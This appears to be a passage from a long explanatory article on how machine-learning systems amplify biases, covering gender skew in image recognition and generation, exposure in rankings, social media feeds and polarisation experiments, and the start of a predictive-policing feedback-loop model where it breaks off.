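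Better data about people has helped more than newer models. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including biased averages and reduced variation. Simulations that used interviews and surveys closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people. Fine-tuning a smaller open model on this kind of data closed 69.3%, although in economic games the model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Fine-tuning also required other participants' real answers to the same questions, so researchers would still have to survey people first.

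## How a slight tilt in the data becomes a strong tilt in the output

A model that gives the most common answer too often makes the members of a group look more alike than they are. It can also widen the gap between groups if their most common answers differ.

### Why the best guess exaggerates

Suppose 53% of the labels in a dataset say "yes", and the inputs contain no clue about which cases those are. A program that answers "yes" with probability q is right in this share of cases:

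accuracy = 0.53 × q + 0.47 × (1 − q) = 0.47 + 0.06 × q

The more often the program answers "yes", the more accurate it is, so the most accurate program answers "yes" every time and is right in 53% of cases. A program that answers "yes" 53% of the time, matching the labels, is right in only 50.2%. Training for accuracy turns a 53/47 split in the labels into a 100/0 split in the output, for a gain of less than three percentage points in accuracy.

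Always answering "yes" is a hard decision, meaning a single chosen answer given in place of the probabilities behind it. Those probabilities can be perfectly calibrated, and a model that draws its answers at random from them keeps the 53%. Many generative models work somewhere between these extremes, because users or developers lower the temperature, T. If p is the original probability of "yes", then:

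share of "yes" = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| "Yes" in the data | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Hard decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 62% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.98% | 100% |

Whether a gap between groups grows or shrinks depends on each group's starting rate. If 53% of men's labels and 47% of women's are "yes", the six-point gap grows to 12 points at T = 0.5, 24 at T = 0.25 and 100 with hard decisions. But if the rates are 90% and 60%, everyone gets a "yes" with hard decisions, and the 30-point gap disappears.

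Real inputs usually contain some clues, so a model falls back on the majority answer only when the clues are weak. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how much this matters when each class of cases has bell-shaped features with the same spread. They measure how well the features separate two classes by the distance D between the class averages, in standard deviations. If 75% of cases belong to the common class, their formula gives these results for the most accurate model possible:

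| Distance D | Share of cases the model assigns to the common class |
|---|---|
| 3 | 76% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

Real data showed a similar pattern. On a dataset about drug use, where the classes overlapped heavily, a model predicted the common class 12 percentage points too often. On breast cancer data, where the classes were easier to separate, the excess was two points. The network trained on people's judgements of faces, 53% of which were "sad", called 65% of new arrays sad. Partial clues may also explain why it didn't call all of them sad.

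In this setting, correcting the excess always makes the model less accurate. But Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that developers can remove without making the model less accurate. When training data are scarce, the usual training method gives too much weight to features that predict only weakly. If most of these weak features are evidence for the same answer, the model predicts that answer too often, even when the labels are split evenly. Removing such features from a network that predicted whether people had labelled a face "attractive" eliminated 95% of the bias without reducing accuracy.

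### The cooking study

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave the first well-known measurement of this effect for gender. The study used imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. The cook was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking. When the trained model was shown new photographs, it labelled the cook as a man only 16% of the time.

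The paper's summary describes this as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%. The percentages are easy to misread because they are gaps, in percentage points, between women's and men's shares, roughly 67 − 33 in the training data and 84 − 16 in the predictions.

The model scored activities, people and objects together and chose the combination with the highest score. This helps when part of a photograph is unclear, since a spatula is a good guess if someone is cooking. It also makes the model more likely to guess that the cook is a woman.

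Across 212 activities, the more common gender's share was an average of 5.0 percentage points higher in the model's output than in its training data. Where one gender made up more than 70% of the training examples, the average increase was 7.2 points. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40.2% to 12.2%, and their share of "tuning" rose from 87.8% to 100%. But amplification occurred in only 46% of activities.

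To reduce the effect, Zhao and colleagues required the predicted gender ratio for each activity to stay within five percentage points of the training ratio. Their method first labels a whole batch of images and counts the results. If there are too few male cooks, it slightly raises the score of "man" in cooking images and labels the batch again, repeating this for up to 100 rounds. The table gives the results for imSitu and for MS-COCO, an image collection in which the task was to recognise objects and the person's gender.

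| | Average amplification before | After | Performance score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities (imSitu) | 4.2 points | 2.5 points | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| Objects (MS-COCO) | 4.0 points | 2.1 points | 45.40% | 45.38% |

The correction barely reduced accuracy, but it was incomplete. Men's share of cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, and 102 activities still missed the five-point target, down from 149. The correction also needs many images at once, because a single photograph has no gender ratio.

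Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, later found a simpler correction for the object task. The model answered "man" for 75.6% of images, although men appeared in only 71.2%. They moved the score cut-off until the two shares matched, and amplification on Zhao and colleagues' own measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Most of the measured amplification on this dataset therefore came from how the model turned scores into decisions.

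### Measuring the direction of amplification

Wang and Russakovsky also found flaws in the measure. Zhao and colleagues had treated an object as male if men appeared in more than half of its images. But MS-COCO contains about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men's 56% share of the oven images is lower than their share of the whole collection. Ovens are therefore associated with women. When the model exaggerated this association, the old measure counted it as a reduction in bias.

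The old measure also can't distinguish two kinds of error. Men appeared in 70% of the keyboard images in the data but 83% in the predictions. This could mean that the model reported keyboards too often in images of men, or that it mistook too many women at keyboards for men. In fact, it reported keyboards less often than it should have in men's images, so the increase came from wrong gender guesses.

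Directional bias amplification separates the two. To measure how a person's group affects the predicted task or label, it first calculates this change for every combination of group and label:

change = (share of the group that the model gives the label) − (share of the group that has the label in the data)

If the label and the group occur together more often than expected by chance, the change keeps its sign. Otherwise its sign is reversed. The measure averages these values over all combinations, so a positive result means the model has strengthened the existing pattern. A second version swaps the roles of group and label to measure how the label affects guesses about the group.

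In the earlier hiring example, managers rated 56% of men and 50% of women suitable, but 80% of men and 50% of women passed the cut-off. The change is 24 points for men and zero for women, so amplification is (24 − 0) / 2 = 12 points. With two groups and one label, the measure is always half the growth in the gap between the groups.

The right fix depends on whether gender is affecting the model's object predictions or objects are affecting its gender guesses. When Wang and Russakovsky covered up the people in photographs, the effect of gender on object predictions disappeared, but the effect of objects on gender guesses grew from 2.7 to 4.9 points because the model had only the objects to guess from. A captioning program could avoid this error by writing "person" instead of "man" or "woman".

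A model can amplify a difference in its data only by making mistakes, since a model that makes none reproduces the data exactly. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies this to software that marks students' work. The gap in marks between students still learning English and their classmates grows if the software gives the classmates more undeserved high marks and denies the learners more high marks they deserved. The paper argues that this is likely when the training data contain few learners.

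Small differences on these measures are hard to interpret, because two models that differ only in the random starting point of their training can be equally accurate but amplify bias to different degrees. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent papers reporting a fairness measure gave no error bars.

### When models amplify most

Photographs of people make it hard to isolate causes, because gender correlates with clothing, setting and much else. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, therefore invented groups that had nothing to do with the task. They took standard collections of small images, such as clothes, animals and vehicles, and randomly assigned half of the categories to a positive class and half to a negative class. Then they inverted some images, like photographic negatives. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive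 images and 80% of the negative ones, which made inversion a useful but unreliable clue to the class, much as gender is a clue to who is cooking.

Models consistently amplified the bias when inversion was partly correlated with the class. They didn't when the two were unrelated, because there was no pattern to exaggerate.

Medium-sized models amplified bias less than smaller or larger ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small model can't learn to recognise the objects well, so it relies on whether the image is inverted, which is easy to detect. They suggest that a large model can recognise both the objects and the inversion, and uses the inversion to become more confident in its answers. Accuracy rose with size over the whole range they tested, so the most accurate model was not the one that amplified bias least.

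Amplification was also strongest early in training. The models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but improved much more slowly on the exceptions. When Hall and colleagues trained models to detect inversion and used the object to define the group, the models weakened the bias early in training instead.

Another experiment varied the difficulty by blending two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. Models weakened the bias when the group photograph was faint and amplified it when that photograph dominated, so amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. This fits the cooking study, in which the activities were hard for the model to recognise and it scored only 24% on its task. But the experiments covered only two classes and two artificial groups, so they can't show how large the effect would be for real people.

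Beyond a certain point, more data reduced amplification. Amplification was also low with very little data, probably because the models failed to learn the pattern.

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, study a related problem mathematically, using a simplified model of a neural network. They compare one model trained on both groups with a separate model for each:

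amplification = (difference in the groups' errors with one shared model) / (difference in their errors with separate models)

A result above 1 means that sharing a model makes the disparity worse. According to the theory, this can happen even if both groups are equally large and neither has a misleading clue like inversion. In the balanced cases studied, models with more adjustable numbers than training examples tended to amplify the disparity, while smaller models tended to reduce it. The right amount of training could also limit amplification.

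Training one model on two groups can also reduce the gap in error between them. In a test with handwritten digits, Subramonian and colleagues gave wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits, but a model trained on both did about equally well on each color because it learned from the cleaner red labels. However, these results concern differences in error, and a model can have equal error rates and still exaggerate a stereotype in its output.

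### The choice of baseline

Measuring amplification requires knowing what was in the training data, which developers of commercial models seldom publish. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate biases relative to both their training data and the people who produced it, two comparisons that can give different results.

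Wang and Russakovsky showed that measured bias amplification depends on the baseline. They tested a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and compared the same answers with three baselines. The model amplified bias by 13.7 points compared with an equal split between "he" and "she", and by 3.7 points compared with Wikipedia, which was part of its training data. Compared with US employment statistics, it reduced bias by 12.5 points.

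Most studies of image generators use employment statistics. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) gave 13 commercial models the same 75 requests for pictures of people at work, none of which mentioned gender.

| Type of job | Men among US workers | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
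| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras, who works for a company that sells such evaluations, concludes that the models amplify stereotypes. That is true of the male jobs, but in the female jobs the images were slightly closer to an equal split than the workforce is. A general tilt toward men fits all three rows better than amplified stereotypes do. The overall share of men also varied widely between models, from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3.

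The tilt is stronger in Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images with four versions and found that women's share was, on average, 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Women are 48% of US scientists but were at most 18% of the scientists in the images. In one version's images, women were 17% of teachers, when the true figure is 74%. This reverses the real gap rather than amplifying it. The bias also did not decline steadily, since the share of men in successive versions was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1%.

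Other studies also find that results differ between mostly male and mostly female jobs. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that models almost always exaggerated male majorities. Flux models exaggerated female majorities more often than they reduced them, while Stable Diffusion models did the opposite. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the image generator Midjourney drew a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Eight of those 11 had employment figures, and in seven of the eight, women made up a larger share of workers than in the US workforce as a whole (47.1%).

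Some models err in the other direction and show the majority group less often than it occurs in reality. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* cites data showing that men hold 73.2% of chief executive posts in US hospitals. OpenAI's DALL-E drew men in all 100 of its images of these executives and Midjourney in 96, but Google's Imagen did so in only 68. Men make up 9.4% of chief nursing officers, but DALL-E drew 46% as men. Women make up 27.3% of critical care doctors, but in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Midjourney drew 9.3% as women and DALL-E 3 drew 78.3%. Training data alone are unlikely to produce DALL-E 3's reversal, so OpenAI may have added a correction like the one Google made to Gemini.

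The use of employment statistics as the target is disputed. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* describes one strand of research that treats any deviation from these statistics as bias. Comparing a picture with them can at least show whether it misrepresents the workforce, but not whether the model or its training data caused the error.

### The caption objection

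Stable Diffusion allows a direct test because its training images and captions are public. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the two for 62 occupations, using this measure:

amplification = |women's share of generated images − 50| − |women's share of training images − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, which is 15 points further from an even split. This amplification averaged 12.57 points across occupations.

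But prompts in bias tests deliberately leave gender out, whereas training captions often mention it when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for pictures of female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The fair comparison is therefore with captions that also omit gender. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention it, women made up 10%, the same share as in the generated images.

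Seshadri and colleagues then made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

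The last figure is so low partly because many of those captions specify which gender to draw. Among captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. So some amplification remains, but most of the original figure comes from a mismatch between how people describe pictures and how they ask for them.

This objection changes the explanation, but someone who asks for an engineer still gets a man 90% of the time, from data in which 75% of the engineers are men. The finding also suggests a different fix. If the model is faithfully copying the images whose captions don't mention gender, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble real requests, as Seshadri and colleagues propose.

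The settings used to generate images can also strengthen a bias. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. High guidance produces better but less varied pictures, much as a low temperature makes text more predictable. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained a model on faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Without retraining, the model weakened this pattern at low guidance and strengthened it at high guidance.

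The number of steps had a similar effect. When Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for portraits of lawyers, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on the number. Image quality stopped improving well before the bias stopped growing, so using fewer steps could reduce the bias slightly with little loss of quality.

### Why zero amplification is not fairness

A system can treat groups very differently even if it doesn't amplify the differences between them. Suppose a court tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and the number it flags in each group equals the number who go on to reoffend.

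| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 325 | 195 |
| Flagged people who do not | 175 | 105 |
| False positive rate | 35% (175 of 500) | 15% (105 of 700) |

The gap between the groups is 20 points in both the data and the output, so there is no amplification. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, since 65% of flagged people in each group reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

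Wang and Russakovsky found this combination in COMPAS, the court risk score described earlier. It amplified bias by close to zero at almost every cut-off, but its false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed widely at all realistic cut-offs. A score that matched the labels perfectly would also reproduce any bias in the arrest records behind them. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend their measure for tasks with a known right answer, such as recognising an object in a photograph, and not for predicting crime.

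Hall and colleagues add that making a gap smaller than it is in the data has drawbacks. If an advantaged group receives a good outcome more often in the data, closing the gap may mean turning down some qualified members of that group while accepting similarly qualified people from the other group. The scores would then no longer be calibrated within each group.

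## How rankings and social media feeds magnify small gaps

A cut-off turns a small difference in scores into a decision to accept some people and reject others. A ranking can have a similar effect without rejecting anyone, because people look mostly at the first few results.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of a website that shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. An applicant's score is the share of employers who would find that person relevant. The three men score slightly higher than the three women, so ranking by score puts all the men first. To estimate how much attention each applicant gets, Singh and Joachims use a formula that is common in research on search engines:

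exposure at position j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

| Position | Applicant | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The women's average score is 0.76 and the men's is 0.79, a difference of 4%. But the women's average exposure is 0.39 and the men's is 0.71, a difference of 45%. Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, which is close to the difference of 0.32 between the two exposure averages. The exposure formula is a convention, and a real website would have to measure how quickly attention falls down the ranking.

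The scores may also be unfair to begin with. Singh and Joachims point out that the three-point gap could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. The ranking would then reduce women's exposure to all employers, including the 97% who have no such bias.

### Sharing out exposure

One remedy is to choose the most useful ranking that satisfies a rule about exposure. The rule might require both groups to get equal average exposure, or exposure in proportion to their average scores. A third version requires each group's clicks, which depend on both exposure and relevance, to be in proportion to its average score.

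Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, start from the principle that equally relevant items should get equal exposure. A fixed ranking of such items can't achieve this because one of them has to come first, so they recommend showing different orders to different users at random.

In the example, the website could toss a coin for each search to decide whether the three men or the three women come first. Both groups would then have an average exposure of 0.55. A ranking's usefulness to employers can be measured by multiplying each applicant's score by their exposure and adding up the results. This total would fall by 0.6%, from 2.581 for the original ranking to an average of 2.567 with the coin toss. To make exposure proportional to scores instead, the website would put the men first in about 53% of searches.

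Singh and Joachims developed a method that finds the solution that reduces a ranking's usefulness the least. It calculates how often each applicant should appear in each position, then converts these probabilities into a set of complete rankings to choose from at random. In a version of the example with slightly different scores, equal exposure reduced the ranking's usefulness by only 0.4%.

The equal-exposure rule makes the rankings only slightly less useful here because the applicants are almost equally good. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would still produce the same mixture of rankings, and about half of employers' attention would go to people who almost never suit them. Rules that use scores are more sensitive to quality, but they also reproduce any bias in the scores. Diaz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in experiments. More randomness made exposure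 more equal but directed less of it to relevant items.

Randomised rankings are also fair only on average. An employer who searches once sees only one order and may hire the person at the top. A fairness rule for groups doesn't reduce differences within each group, so one man can still get far more exposure than another whose score is 0.01 lower.

### Selecting from the extremes

Small gaps also grow when a system picks a few items from many. Suppose groups A and B have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but A's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. The groups overlap so much that a random member of B outscores a random member of A 44% of the time. The table shows the effect of raising the cut-off.

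| Share of group B above the cut-off | Share of group A above it | How many times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.9% | 1.2 |
| 5% | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |

A bell curve thins out faster and faster toward its end, so moving it by a fixed distance makes a larger proportional difference there. A company that interviews half of its applicants would barely notice the gap between the groups, but one that interviews one in a thousand would see nearly twice as many people from A as from the other group.

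This result depends on the groups having the same spread. If group A's standard deviation were 0.9 instead of 1, its members would be only about two-thirds as common as B's above the highest cut-off, despite their higher average. A difference in averages therefore poorly predicts which group will be more common at the top unless the spreads are also known.

### How feeds choose posts

Social media feeds combine a ranking with strict selection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, explain that most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely a user is to react to a post in some way. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In a simple version, the platform gives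 each kind a weight w and adds up the predictions:

score = w₁ × (chance of a like) + w₂ × (chance of a reply) + w₃ × (chance of a share) + …

Suppose a feed has 1,000 candidate posts for a user and shows the ten with the highest scores. If 10% of the candidates are hostile political posts, and they score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than the other posts, they will take up about 16% of the places. Posts at the top also get more attention, and therefore more clicks, so an early lead can grow.

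Platforms know little about how one person will react to a new post, so they also rely on the behaviour of people with similar histories. This assumes that people who acted alike in the past want the same things now. Suppose people with one kind of history react to 11% of left-leaning posts and 10% of right-leaning ones. If the posts are otherwise alike, every left-leaning post gets a higher score, and only left-leaning posts appear at the top of these people's feeds. People with the opposite history see only right-leaning posts. A difference of one percentage point in behaviour has produced completely separate feeds, even for people who wanted a mixture.

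Real scores depend on much more than politics, so real feeds overlap far more. But *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which combining engagement ranking with personalisation increased both audience polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

### Three meanings of polarisation

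Claims that feeds polarise people can refer to content, exposure or attitudes. Content is polarised if posts are highly partisan or hostile to the other side. Exposure is polarised if people on each side mostly see posts from their own side. Attitudes are polarised if people's opinions move apart, or if they come to dislike the other side more (affective polarisation). Surveys often measure this dislike with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

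Polarisation in a feed's content, in whose posts people see, and in what people think can change separately. A feed of angry posts from both parties has polarised content but mixed exposure. Exposure can also be polarised without any political content, as in a feed of holiday photos from friends who all vote the same way. Either feed may leave people's opinions unchanged.

### What ranking does to content and exposure

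Twitter had an unusual way to measure the effect of ranking. When it introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first from the accounts a person follows. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with users who had the personalised feed. They calculated:

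amplification = (share of personalised-feed users who saw the tweets) / (share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

The tweets came from 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not significant. The largest gaps were in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

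Among individual politicians, however, there was no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose the algorithm gives two politicians 100 extra readers each. Their party gains 200 readers if these are all different people, but only 100 if they are the same people.

Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme parties. Where far-left or far-right parties had substantial numbers of legislators, the algorithm generally amplified them less than moderate parties. The study did not establish why the right gained more. It probably also understates the effect of ranking, because users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that others had found through personalised feeds and then shared.

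Milli and colleagues examined the tone of tweets, which is hard to infer from a party's place on the political spectrum. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' personalised feeds and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the newest tweets, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and angrier by 0.47. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

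The users did not particularly want this. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but its political tweets lower (by 0.18). When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and hostility fell, almost entirely because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side hardly changed. The reranking made the content less polarised but may have made users' exposure to political views more one-sided. With only about 20 tweets to choose from per user, the test could not show whether people would welcome more civil posts from their opponents.

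A later experiment also compared X's two feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each feed in the summer of 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
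| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed mainly showed less news and more entertainment, but it also increased conservative posts more than liberal ones. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one, but both Democrats and other users also saw more posts by activists on their own side.

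Polarised exposure on Facebook was common but rarely extreme. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. Of the posts the median user saw, 50.4% came from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% came from sources on the other side. About one in five users got more than 75% of their posts from like-minded sources. These figures reflect people's choice of friends as well as Facebook's ranking. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political.

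### The 2020 election experiments

Academic researchers and employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested several changes to the platforms' feeds around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In their experiment with 23,377 people, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months and left the control group's feeds unchanged. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of the posts that the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other political side rose by a smaller amount, from 20.7% to 27.9%, because many of the replacements came from politically mixed sources. People who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to react to the ones they did see.

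Nyhan and colleagues found no significant change in any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of them. They calculated that the experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 standard deviations.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more political and untrustworthy content. Neither affective nor issue polarisation changed significantly.

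A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. According to a summary by the science news portal Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. It also reduced people's knowledge of the news but did not significantly affect political polarisation.

### Experiments that did change attitudes

Experiments on X have found effects on attitudes, though not always on the same ones. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile content directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), a study later published in *Science*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could rearrange their X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party or support for political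 violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

For one week, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more for others. Compared with a control group, seeing 91% fewer of these posts made participants' feelings toward the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-point thermometer, and seeing 23% more made them 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the plausible range for the first is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The change in exposure also affected how angry and sad participants felt while using X, but not the emotions they reported after the experiment.

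These results show that hostile posts can affect feelings toward the other party, but they do not show how much X's own ranking contributes to this effect. Piccardi and colleagues found that users engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with flagged posts than with moderate political ones. If that is generally true, ranking by engagement would spread hostile posts mainly because they are political.

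Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm by randomly assigning 4,965 active users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved a combined measure of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Affective polarisation and party loyalty didn't change.

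Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people who used the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists they had seen there. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a person follows, so those activists' posts still appear after the algorithm is switched off. This could also help explain why chronological feeds had no effect in the Meta experiments. But only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had used the chronological feed beforehand, and people who deliberately choose it may react differently for other reasons. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference, but personality could still explain some of it.

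*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election, in a larger and longer experiment than these two on X. It gave 9,386 people a browser extension for Facebook, Reddit and X, and assigned them to their normal feeds or one of five new rankings. One ranking moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Others favoured posts likely to interest supporters of both parties, posts that contradicted political stereotypes, or news from a range of reliable outlets.

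Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two rankings had significant effects on their own: the one that moved outrage down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). But the rankings did not significantly affect empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X, so a less polarising feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

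Stray and colleagues regard their 1.5-degree effect as similar to Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but the first is a change in the gap between two ratings, while the second is a change in the rating of the other party alone. The results agree mainly in that both effects are small and in the same direction.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed feeds in different ways. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed, which affected birthday greetings as well as political attacks and reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility. On Facebook, a chronological feed reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes may have offset each other.

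The amount of politics in the feed also matters. Political content made up about a third of what participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw on X, partly because the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any. On Facebook it was a small fraction, so even a large change in the ranking may have made little difference to the political information people received overall, including from television and friends.

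The studies also differ in which attitudes they measured. How people feel about a party they have opposed for decades is hard to change in a few weeks, especially during an election campaign. Opinions about a recent event are less settled, which may be why X's algorithm affected views on the Trump investigations but not affective polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* recommends that researchers measure both stable attitudes and reactions to specific content, so that a lack of change is easier to interpret. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to specific content by asking people how they felt about the other side after each tweet. The algorithm's tweets made those feelings worse by 0.17 standard deviations, but the study could not tell whether the effect lasted.

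Sample size is a less convincing explanation. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was more than twice as large as Stray and colleagues' study and, by its researchers' estimate, could have detected an effect of the size found in that study. Its result is good evidence that reducing like-minded sources in this way did little to reduce affective polarisation in late 2020. It is weaker evidence about increasing them, which the researchers chose not to test for ethical reasons.

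These studies also did not test what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Politicians and journalists would have a reason to write different posts. Stray and colleagues expect this to increase the benefits, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people cannot test it. Comparisons with chronological feeds have the same problem, because people have already learned to write posts that the algorithm rewards, and they follow accounts that it once showed them.

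## How a system's decisions shape the data it learns from

Social media feeds influence the behaviour that later rankings learn from. Other systems shape their data more directly, because they record outcomes only for the cases they select. A lender can observe repayment only on the loans it makes, and police on patrol discover crime only where they go. This selection can skew what a system learns even when every record is accurate, so it differs from the problem of biased labels that models inherit from human institutions.

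### A model of patrols

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, study the place-based kind with a simple model. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day has three steps:

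1. The officer draws a ball at random, patrols the area it stands for, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

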